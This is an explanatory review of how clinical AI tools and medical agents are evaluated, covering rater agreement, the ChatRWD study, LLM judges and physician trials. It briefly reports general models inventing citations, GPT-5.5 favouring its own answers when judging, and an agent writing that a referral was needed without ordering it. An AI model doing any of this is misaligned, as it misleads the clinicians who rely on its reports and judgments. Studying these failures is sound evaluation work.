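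Rating answers on separate scales can reveal differences that a single score could hide. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five clinicians gave ChatGPT 5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly the same score for logical consistency, between 4.02 and 4.10 out of 5, but scored them 4.03, 3.65 and 3.49 respectively for medical accuracy. However, the clinicians disagreed a lot. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the scores reflected only real differences between answers. By a standard formula, the reliability of a single clinician's scores would be about 0.16.

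Clearer definitions may also help. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes a scale for causal claims. An answer scores 1 if an unsupported claim distorts its conclusion, 2 if it confuses an association with the effect of an intervention, and 3 if it is plausible but leaves out an important qualification. It earns no extra credit for a counterfactual claim that the case doesn't call for. The claim that atorvastatin adds no risk would probably score 1 on this scale. Researchers would still have to test whether raters agree when they use it.

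### Newer tests with traceable answers

The models in both studies are several generations old, and none worked as an agent. They couldn't look up a guideline, query a patient's records or run an analysis, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems would perform. But the weaknesses in the answer keys and ratings would affect a test of any model. Some newer tests avoid them by taking answers from sources readers can check.

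Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, built 467 questions from published prescribing rules. One rule is to reduce the dose of tramadol, a painkiller, in older adults whose kidney function is below 30 mL per minute. In one question, the patient is 73 and has kidney function of 52 mL per minute, so the rule doesn't apply. One model correctly concluded this but then chose the wrong answer based on a general concern about tramadol and kidneys.

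Across 28 models, average accuracy was 63.6% on ordinary questions and 45.1% on questions in which a changed detail determined whether a rule applied. The models were right 57.7% of the time when the change triggered a warning, but only 37.1% of the time when it removed one. In 85.6% of the wrong answers to questions where the change removed a warning, the model had mentioned the changed detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, but it answered both versions of a question correctly in only 48.3% of pairs.

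Hou and colleagues call the changed questions counterfactual, but the questions describe a different patient, so they don't belong to Pearl's third level. Experts checked every question and initially agreed on whether it was valid 85.3% of the time. As in the example of the two raters, this figure needs correcting for chance, because two reviewers who each passed a random 92% of the questions would agree just as often.

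Mohan and Karaletsos (2025), in *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, took the correct answers from a curated database that describes how a drug works as a chain of steps from drug to disease. They changed one step, for example by supposing that a protein no longer has its usual effect in certain patients, and asked whether the drug would still work. Models did worse when the change was deep in the chain than when it involved the drug directly. A model could lose marks for an answer based on a real mechanism that the database omits.

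For questions about which treatment works better, *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) uses reference answers that experts assigned from systematic reviews of randomised trials. The reference answers to these interventional questions are therefore based on actual interventions.

A correct choice of treatment doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) reports a pilot on heart disease in which GPT-5.4, given no reference material, chose the right treatment 94.8% of the time, but its causal claims had no measurable support. This may be partly an artefact of the scoring, which matches claims to numbered entries in a database that the model hadn't seen in that condition. When the model had the relevant entries, its F1 score for the causal links reached 0.838 out of 1.

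Reviewers can also check the reasoning one step at a time. In *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings* (2026), a model reads a hospital patient's chart and draws a causal graph of what happened, quoting the chart to support its reasoning. Reviewers see the graph, the reasoning and the patient's timeline side by side, so they can question one arrow in the graph instead of giving the whole answer a single score.

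## Physicians judging evidence for treatment questions: the ChatRWD comparison

Doctors often have to choose between two treatments that nobody has compared in patients like theirs. An AI system can help by finding the closest published studies or by analysing patient records to produce new evidence. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model, retrieval-augmented generation*, Low, Jackson and colleagues (2025) had nine physicians judge how well five systems answered 50 questions about treatment.

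### Five systems and fifty questions

ChatRWD, a product of the company Atropos Health, runs a new study for each question. Its language model identifies the patient group, the two treatments and the outcome in the question, then looks each up in a library of almost 2,000 definitions, such as the diagnosis codes that count as a metastatic tumour. The user can correct these choices. Fixed rules turn the chosen definitions into a database query, a separate engine does the statistics on US patient records, and the language model summarises the result. As in THESEUS, the model doesn't write the statistical code.

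OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and drug labels, and its language model summarises the results, with links. The other three systems were general models: ChatGPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their prompt included instructions to cite studies and to indicate when they could not answer.

When nobody has studied a question, OpenEvidence can only report on related research, and a general model can only extrapolate from its training. ChatRWD can still compare patients who had each treatment if its database has enough of them. It is no longer the only system that can do this, as *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* describes an agent that produces new evidence from one medical centre's records.

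Physicians had sent some of the 50 questions to Atropos, and the researchers modelled the rest on such requests. Every question compared two active treatments and suited a study of existing records. The 2024 preprint, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems*, describes the selection as limited to questions "potentially answerable by ChatRWD". Three people searched the literature and found no study that matched the disease, both treatments and the outcome for 23 of the questions. The researchers deliberately made these novel questions a large share of the set.

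Atropos funded the study, and Atropos staff chose the questions, ran them through ChatRWD, decided which were novel, and trained the reviewers. Another author sits on the company's board. The nine reviewers were also authors, but worked for neither Atropos nor OpenEvidence.

### How the physicians marked the answers

Each physician independently judged four things about every answer:

- whether the system had given an answer at all;
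- whether it was relevant to the question (yes, mixed or no);
- whether reasonable evidence supported it (yes, mixed or no);
- whether it was good enough to "justify or change" their practice (yes or no), which the researchers call "actionable".

They also picked the best of the five answers to each question. The researchers settled disagreements by vote. An answer counted as relevant or supported if at least five of the nine reviewers voted "yes", and as partly relevant or partly supported if it needed the "mixed" votes to reach five. An answer with four votes for "yes", one for "mixed" and four for "no" would therefore be "partly relevant", although almost half the reviewers thought it was irrelevant.

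| | Answered | Relevant and evidence-based | Actionable | Best (ties count for both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatRWD | 94% | 58% | 44% | 60% |
| OpenEvidence | 86% | 24% | 30% | 46% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 58% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 2% | 2% | 0% |

These scores are out of date, because all five systems have changed since 2024. The general models did badly mainly because they cited irrelevant or invented studies. The researchers couldn't find about a quarter of ChatGPT-4's citations and almost half of those from the other two general models.

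The comparison between ChatRWD and OpenEvidence depends heavily on the choice of questions:

| | ChatRWD | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Novel questions: relevant and evidence-based | 15 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| Novel questions: actionable | 12 of 23 | 2 of 23 |
| Other questions: relevant and evidence-based | 14 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Other questions: actionable | 10 of 27 | 13 of 27 |

At these rates, OpenEvidence would have given more actionable answers overall than ChatRWD if fewer than about a fifth of the questions had been novel. Even with 46% novel questions, ChatRWD's lead on this measure was not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

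ChatRWD has a larger lead on relevance and evidence because its answers fit the questions more exactly. Both systems gave answers that were at least partly relevant and partly supported for 86% of questions. But ChatRWD can build a study of exactly the patients in the question, while OpenEvidence often had to cite a study of other patients, such as people with ulcerative colitis when the question was about Crohn's disease.

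### What "actionable" meant

Low and colleagues call actionability the stricter criterion, but the reviewers rated 15 of OpenEvidence's answers actionable and only 12 fully relevant and evidence-based. For ChatRWD, they rated 29 answers relevant and evidence-based but only 22 actionable. The physicians seem, reasonably, to have been readier to act on published research that nearly matched the question than on an exact match from an analysis that nobody else had checked.

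At least one of them also answered the item as if it asked "would you consider changing your clinical practice". In comments printed with the preprint, this reviewer explained that they doubted a ChatRWD report alone would ever change an important prescription. ChatRWD's 44% may therefore include answers that a physician would want to confirm before using.

Another problem is that the item does not distinguish an answer that "justifies" a physician's existing practice from one that "changes" it. An AI system that only confirmed what physicians already believed could therefore score well without affecting any decision.

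The standard for good evidence also differed between systems. For the four systems that cite literature, a "yes" meant that every cited study existed and was appropriate. ChatRWD cites nothing, so reviewers had to judge its analysis, and the marking scheme didn't define a "yes" for that case.

Agreement on actionability was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.38 across all the answers. It was 0.24 for ChatRWD's answers alone and also 0.24 for OpenEvidence's alone. The overall figure is higher partly because physicians easily agreed that answers with invented citations were useless.

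### Could the physicians spot a confounded analysis?

One of the novel questions was whether lung-cancer patients survive longer on osimertinib alone or on alectinib plus an immunotherapy drug. Osimertinib and alectinib treat tumours with changes in different genes, so doctors rarely have to choose between them, which may be why no study of the question had been published. A difference in survival could come entirely from the tumours. Adjusting for tumour type would not help, because that requires patients with the same kind of tumour on both treatments.

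To judge whether such an analysis was confounded, a reviewer would have to know which variables ChatRWD had adjusted for and which were missing from the records. The reviewers' comments suggest that they couldn't reliably tell. One praised ChatRWD's propensity matching, which adjusts for recorded confounders, while another recommended that it start adjusting for confounders. A third warned about unmeasured confounders, and a fourth was uncomfortable about not knowing what calculations the system had done.

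The reviewers were better at spotting mistakes in study definitions. ChatRWD had counted antibiotics as migraine drugs in one study and included arm operations in a study of leg surgery. In 45% of its answers, a majority of the reviewers noted a misspecified study. The published list of problems with the evidence contains only small samples and bad citations. Some reviewers may have noticed confounding, but the list includes only problems that at least five of them reported.

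Comparing ChatRWD's results with published ones would have been a more direct test, and it was possible for many of the 27 questions with existing research, especially where there had been a randomised trial. One reviewer noticed that some of ChatRWD's seemingly strong results contradicted good published studies, but Low and colleagues do not report how many did. The 58% therefore measures how convincing physicians found the answers, and some convincing answers may have been wrong.

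### Two newer comparisons that disagree

Two studies from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with newer general models and came to opposite conclusions. Neither included ChatRWD. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the dispute. In one study, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone had 12 blinded physicians rate answers to 100 real clinical questions, with three physicians rating each answer. The general models did better than OpenEvidence.

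In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. In the main analysis of accuracy, OpenEvidence won more often than it lost, by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost more often than it won, by 21.1 points.

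In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of product that won. The NYU team took theirs from a ChatGPT service for organisations, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. People may ask the two products different things, but that can't fully explain the studies' opposite results, since OpenEvidence also led by 14.1 points on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark made by OpenAI.

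Answer length could explain part of GPT-5.5's poor result. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer.

Both studies have also faced questions about commercial interests. OpenEvidence ran the survey for Feng and colleagues. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% of them completed the survey. The company accuses the NYU team of an undisclosed conflict of interest, while Oermann says the team disclosed its relevant interests and stands by the results.

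### Designing a better rating study

The simplest way to avoid disputes about the questions is to sample them at random from several sources before anyone knows which system can answer them. Unanswerable questions should stay in, as they are part of a physician's work. Krump, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions*, instead used 12 questions written by ChatGPT, which are weak evidence of what physicians ask. The list should also be proofread, since the one in the ChatRWD study repeats a question about rheumatoid arthritis and includes another question with no outcome.

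Raters should know the specialty each question concerns. Of ChatRWD's nine reviewers, four worked in a children's hospital, two in emergency medicine, two in biomedical informatics and one in surgery, but they judged questions about lung cancer in adults and Crohn's disease in men over 50. Feng and colleagues matched raters by specialty, which is a clear improvement. For an analysis of patient records, the panel also needs epidemiologists to judge the statistical adjustment, while the clinicians judge whether the answer matters.

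A strength of the ChatRWD study was its use of nine reviewers per answer. If a single physician's ratings have a reliability of 0.24, a standard formula gives 0.49 for the average of three physicians and 0.74 for the average of nine. Researchers need fewer raters per answer if they only want to compare systems' average ratings over many questions, as Feng and colleagues did.

Blinding raters to which system wrote an answer is harder when they have to judge its evidence. Low and colleagues didn't attempt it because each system's format was easy to recognise. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* put every answer in the same format and removed characteristic phrases and reference lists, but without references, raters can't check the sources. Feng and colleagues showed citations to a third of their physicians. The others saw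 only the text but still had to rate the quality of the sources. Putting every answer and its references in the same format would keep the evidence while hiding most clues to which system wrote it.

For the rating items, many researchers use QUEST, which Tam and colleagues present in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*. It has 17 dimensions, grouped under five principles whose initials form the name:

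- quality of information, such as accuracy and completeness;
- understanding and reasoning;
- expression style and persona;
- safety and harm;
- trust and confidence.

QUEST would have separated several things that "actionable" combined, but it needs additions for causal questions. *Four general‐purpose large language models* lists the 13 dimensions of an adapted version, none of which mentions confounding. Researchers could check whether raters understood the analysis by asking them to name the most important confounder and say whether the analysis adjusted for it.

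Each point on a scale also needs a definition. The adapted version runs from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", so two surgeons who judge an answer the same way may give it different scores. To measure usefulness, researchers could ask physicians what they would have done without the answer, what they would do with it, and whether they would act at once, look for a second source or wait for a trial.

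Harm needs a separate score because the adapted version averages all 13 dimensions, and an answer that scored 1 for harm and 5 for everything else would still average 4.7. Neither Low and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues had an item for harm, although two of ChatRWD's reviewers commented that advice from the general models could be fatal.

Researchers should report agreement for each item and system, corrected for chance. Feng and colleagues report that raters agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but this counts ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale as agreement. By that measure, two people rating at random would agree 52% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the items and only 0.09 for how easy an answer was to verify. Raters can discuss disagreements afterwards to reach a consensus, as in *A comparative evaluation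 of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, but the original ratings show how much they differed.

CHART, a reporting guideline for studies of health chatbots, covers much of the remaining information. According to *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, CHART emphasises archiving the answers and reporting the model's identity, how the researchers developed the prompts and asked the questions, the reference standard, and any potentially harmful responses. Sallam, Barakat and Sallam (2024) proposed an earlier checklist, METRICS, in *A Preliminary Checklist (METRICS) to Standardize the Design and Reporting of Studies*. *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, which follows CHART, also reports the subscription plan and the dates of the queries, since a product can change while its name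 stays the same.

Low and colleagues publish their prompt and identify the versions of the three general models, but not those of ChatRWD or OpenEvidence. For a system that analyses records, the version of the database also matters. ChatRWD's database is listed as having 63 million patients in the preprint and 159 million in the journal article, but the scores are identical in both.

### Can models replace the physicians?

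Physicians' time is expensive, so many researchers have a language model judge the answers instead. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that the evidence came mostly from benchmarks, simulations, old datasets and small expert panels.

A measure's name can obscure who did the judging. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EndoCogniAgent*, report a "clinical acceptance rate" of 71% for an agent that interprets endoscopy images, but a language model decided what to accept. Clinicians also rated answers blind and preferred the agent's to those of the comparison systems. Those ratings are better evidence for the agent's ranking than for the 71% figure.

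Agreement between a judge and clinicians also needs to be corrected for chance. If the judge and the clinicians each accepted 71% of answers and agreed with each other on about 71%, kappa would be only about 0.3, which is too low to rely on the judge for individual answers.

Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same pairs of answers that their physicians had compared. The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. Agreement with the physicians' rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three models' judgments gave an average of −0.07, lower than Gemini's or Claude's alone.

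Those results show where models and physicians differ, but not who is right. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoided this problem by planting known errors. She started with 193 correct runs of agents working in simulated patient records and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models then judged every run. The main measure was:

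Δ = P(flagged | faulty run) − P(flagged | correct run)

A judge that flags everything catches every error but gets a Δ of zero.

When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and Δ was about zero. A Δ near zero was unavoidable for errors that left the final answer unchanged, since the judges saw the same text in both versions. When they also saw the agent's actions, reasoning and retrieved data, Δ rose to 0.75. The retrieved data made a large difference, but the reasoning didn't help overall and made misreported values harder to detect.

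Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch, even when judges had all the information. In a sample of 40 verdicts that wrongly passed a run as safe, nine included an explanation that a value contradicted the record. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, which every other judge caught. False alarms would also be a problem in practice, because if one run in a hundred contained an error, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

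Ghafouri's judges were fairly small models, so the strongest current ones may do better. None of the planted errors involved confounding, but the method would work for it. Researchers could take a sound analysis, remove an important confounder from the adjustment or start follow-up at the wrong time, and see whether physicians and models notice. They would have to show the judges the code and the patient definitions, because neither a physician nor a model can know from ChatRWD's summary alone that its migraine drugs include antibiotics.

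Simple rules can do part of the checking. In Ghafouri's study, a majority of the judges caught 87% of the errors, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and together they caught 97%. A similar checker for causal analyses could confirm that follow-up starts at the same point in both groups and that the model includes every confounder on a list, though someone who knows the disease would have to write that list.

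## Physicians working with an agent: accuracy, trust and patient outcomes

Patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, often have several treatments over many years. To choose the next one, a doctor may have to search a decade of letters, scans and blood tests. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could answer questions from such records. The records came from 811 patients at a Munich hospital, with a median of 55 documents per patient.

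### How the oncologists formed a consensus

The researchers wrote 48 types of question and drew five for each of 100 patients. Two of four oncologists answered each question from the records, without seeing each other's answers or the agent's. The two gave the same answer to 65.2% of the 500 questions, and a senior haematologist settled another 28.6%. The researchers dropped the remaining 6.2%, nearly always because both oncologists had abstained, and kept 469 questions.

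| Difficulty | Example | Two oncologists agreed | Agent matched the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact | Has the patient had a transplant of their own stem cells? | 83.3% | 86.1% |
| Combine dates and documents | What was the best response to the first treatment? | 74.6% | 79.5% |
| Apply several criteria | Is the patient eligible for CAR-T therapy? | 61.4% | 65.1% |

Overall, the agent matched the consensus 79.6% of the time. The same language model scored 75.8% when it was instead given as much of the record as would fit in its input. The agent's lead was about 1 percentage point on the easiest questions and 9.4 points on the hardest.

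Most of this lead seems to come from a library of written instructions, such as how to tell a planned treatment from one the patient received. Without the library, the agent scored 76.6%. Removing any other single component lowered its score by at most 0.4 points.

The agent was finding the facts that a doctor needs before asking a causal question. None of the questions put to it was about the effect of a treatment.

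### Was the agent as good as an oncologist?

The table's two columns measure different things, so they don't show that the agent did slightly better than an oncologist. The agent was compared with a consensus, and the oncologist with one colleague. A consensus is more reliable than one colleague's opinion, so a good answer should match it more easily.

Moll and colleagues compare error rates instead. In one run, the agent was wrong on 57 of the 469 questions (12.2%). The oncologists disagreed on substance, not just wording or detail, on 64 (13.6%). Moll and colleagues call these rates comparable.

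However, when two oncologists disagree, usually only one of them is wrong. If that was true each time, the average oncologist would have made 32 errors on 469 questions, or 6.8%. The difference is larger for errors that could change a treatment decision. The agent made 33 of these, while the oncologists had 12 disagreements this serious, or about six errors each under the same assumption.

This estimate is somewhat unfair to the agent. It leaves out mistakes that both oncologists made, and the researchers chose the agent's worst run of ten for the error analysis. Of the 115 answers in that run that differed from the consensus, the haematologist judged 39 defensible and found another 11 where the agent was right and the consensus wrong. The haematologist had also drafted the questions and settled the oncologists' disagreements, so an outside judge might have classified some cases differently.

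The agent also cites the documents behind each answer. Two reviewers checked the citations for 48 answers that matched the consensus and 48 that did not. The citations fully supported all of the matching answers, but also 26 of the others. A doctor who rejected only the answers with incomplete support would therefore have accepted more than half of those that differed from the consensus.

To test the agent on a second hospital's records, the researchers ran it unchanged on 89 questions about 20 patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database behind RWE-bench. It matched the consensus on 84.9%, compared with 74.1% to 79.2% for three simpler methods. The result is encouraging because these records were in English instead of German, but the sample is small, and two of the same Munich oncologists supplied the initial answers.

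### Tasks with checkpoints

The myeloma agent only had to answer questions, but *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) also requires agents to order tests, prescribe drugs and write notes. Its 100 tasks are based on cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The tasks run in a working copy of a hospital record system and take an average of 27 tool calls each.

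The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total. The medical content came from the specialist's original advice, a language model helped with the drafting, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks and checkpoints. A program can easily verify some checkpoints, such as whether the agent prescribed the right drug at the right dose. For others, a language model grades the agent's reasoning or notes against a list of required points.

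An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of tasks on average and 28% in all three runs. Requiring every checkpoint to be passed lowers the score, as it does for whole studies in RWE-bench. For example, an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of tasks. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

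In one task, a 69-year-old woman had adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones from the adrenal glands. The cause was in her pituitary gland, but Claude Opus 4.6 concluded from a blood test that her adrenal glands had failed. It recommended an unnecessary drug that could have raised her blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral, but never ordered one.

Checkpoints can show that the agent got the diagnosis wrong and omitted the referral. A physician's overall score on the same task wouldn't reveal either error, but it would show how demanding the checkpoints are. The checkpoints describe what a panel thinks a complete response should include, and a busy specialist might leave some of it out. Liu and colleagues examined the reasoning failures of the two best models and found that most were omissions, such as a missing dose or monitoring plan, and that wrong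 conclusions were rare. They report no scores for physicians, so nobody knows whether physicians would score higher than 46%.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, gave physicians and agents the same task. Both started with the arrival record of an emergency patient with chest pain, ordered tests one at a time and then named a diagnosis. On 307 cases, the best model scored 3.41 out of 5 and four physicians averaged 2.70. The model missed 24.8% of time-critical conditions, such as heart attacks, and the physicians missed 33.6%.

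This is far from a fair expert baseline. The physicians worked in China with machine-translated records from Boston, using unfamiliar software. The researchers also had to discard submissions that included no tests or took less than 30 seconds, which suggests that some physicians weren't trying very hard.

### Which answers do physicians trust?

An agent can help a physician only if the physician accepts enough of its right answers and rejects enough of its wrong ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with three physicians and 315 cases from sources such as medical exams and image quizzes. It compared OpenAI's o3 using tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o.

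The physicians preferred the reasoning of the version with tools in 84.1% of cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. In one case, a woman with asthma had a racing heart. The model recommended adenosine when it had no tools, but with tools it found a guideline warning against adenosine for people with asthma and chose verapamil, the correct answer.

The physicians also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The agent gave 110 right answers and 205 wrong ones, and the physicians ranked 49 of the wrong ones (23.9%) first. Yan and colleagues count these 49 as over-reliance.

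That conclusion is too strong, because the physicians had to put one answer first even when all three were wrong. Random ranking would have put a third of the agent's wrong answers first. The physicians also put 105 of the agent's 110 right answers first, so they were fairly good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The study can't show what they would have done with a patient, because they never made a decision of their own.

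### Citations that help and mislead

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured reliance more directly, by recording when physicians changed their answers. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw an answer from CORA, an agent that searches guidelines and textbooks, and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

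Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did depended strongly on whether they thought the citations supported CORA:

| | No passage seemed to support CORA | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

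Chanda and colleagues argue that passages about the right disease make wrong advice look well founded, even when they don't show that the answer is correct. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the 95% interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%.

The comparison may also be confounded, because physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. Those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely both to see support in the passage and to change their minds. Researchers could test this by randomly varying which passages accompany the same wrong answer. The overall gain of 11.8 points may not be entirely due to CORA, since the study had no control group and some physicians might have corrected themselves on a second look.

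Other evidence on over-reliance is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study from 2023 in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. In an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians were no less accurate when an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, but medical students were more likely to defer to it. Experience can't fully explain these differences, because 33 of the 46 physicians who used CORA had at least four years of practice after training.

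### Randomised trials of assistance

Early trials randomly assigned physicians to work with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a model scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model did not ensure that physicians used its good answers.

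Another trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and testing. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, according to *AI Consilium*. In Kyoto, the pilot trial *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* compared editing a model's draft discharge summaries with writing them from scratch, and 17 physicians completed it. Editing saved about a minute per summary, but the 95% interval ran from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. All three trials used written or simulated cases, so they couldn't measure patients' outcomes.

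Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of the care. They randomly assigned 103 officers to use the clinics' record system with or without a language model that automatically commented on their work. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted how many had a treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

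Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The direction probably changed because clinic is a confounder, like stone size in the kidney-stone example. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. The estimates favoured the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics.

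The adjusted result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore doesn't establish a benefit, but a small one is possible. The trial found no sign that the AI caused harm, though it was too small to rule out rare harms.

The AI seemed to improve the officers' decisions. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher in the AI group. But the officers ignored much of the advice. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised a serious alert, and they rated its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5%.

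None of these four trials tested causal reasoning itself, and in all of them a clinician made the final decision. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* comes closer to testing an agent on an interventional question, how to treat a stroke. With the system's help, doctors who weren't stroke specialists made the correct treatment decision 84.6% of the time, up from 60.0%. A clinician still made the final decision, and the figures measure correct decisions, not patients' recovery.

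### Measuring clinical utility

Hruza, Sjölander and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials*, define clinical utility as:

E[Y(f(Z))] − E[Y]

Here Z is the information about a patient, f is a rule that recommends a treatment based on Z, and Y is the outcome. The first term is the average outcome if every patient got the recommended treatment, and the second is the average outcome under usual care.

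The formula doesn't include accuracy. Suppose 1,000 patients have a chest infection. In 960 of them, the cause is one of two bacteria, both treatable with the same antibiotic. The other 40 have tuberculosis, which needs different drugs. Doctors name the right cause in 700 patients, never suspect tuberculosis, and give everyone the antibiotic. As a result, 950 recover.

One tool distinguishes the two bacteria very well and raises correct diagnoses to 900. Everyone still gets the same antibiotic and the same 950 patients recover, so the tool's utility is 0.950 − 0.950 = 0. A second tool raises correct diagnoses only to 730, but the 30 extra diagnoses are all of tuberculosis. If 27 of these patients recover on the right drugs, the second tool's utility is 0.977 − 0.950 = 0.027, or 27 more recoveries per 1,000 patients.

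Utility can also be zero even when decisions change. Hruza and colleagues simulate a rule that treats many patients differently from usual care but leaves the average outcome the same, because the gains and losses cancel out.

Researchers can estimate utility from existing records by emulating a trial. The average under usual care is simply the average in the records. For the other term, they can use weighting:

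E[Y(f(Z))] = E[Y × 1(T = f(Z)) / P(T = f(Z) | Z)]

T is the treatment the patient received, and 1(T = f(Z)) is 1 if that treatment matches the rule and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore uses only patients whose treatment matched the rule, and gives more weight to those for whom a match was unlikely. It holds under the same conditions as the adjustment formula.

Weighting can be unreliable with small samples. In the simulation where the true utility was zero, its 95% intervals contained zero 94% of the time with 2,000 patients, but only about 30% of the time with 200.

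The formula also assumes that doctors follow the rule. If they use their own judgement, as the Kenyan officers did, the emulation estimates what the advice could achieve rather than the tool's actual effect. The Kenyan trial randomly assigned access to the tool, so it measured the tool's effect as the officers used it.

### What studies have to report

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small, early studies in which clinicians use an AI system in live care. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, how the system fits into the users' work, and how far users followed its advice. They should also report errors, harms and any changes to the system during the study. These details help researchers decide whether a larger trial is worthwhile and what it should test.

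CONSORT-AI extends CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to identify the version of the AI system and explain how they selected its input data and handled poor or missing data. They also have to say what expertise its users need, how its output contributed to decisions, and how they analysed its errors.

Neither guideline sets a minimum accuracy or benefit, so a study can satisfy every item and still describe a useless tool. Identifying an agent's version means describing its scaffold as well as naming its language model.
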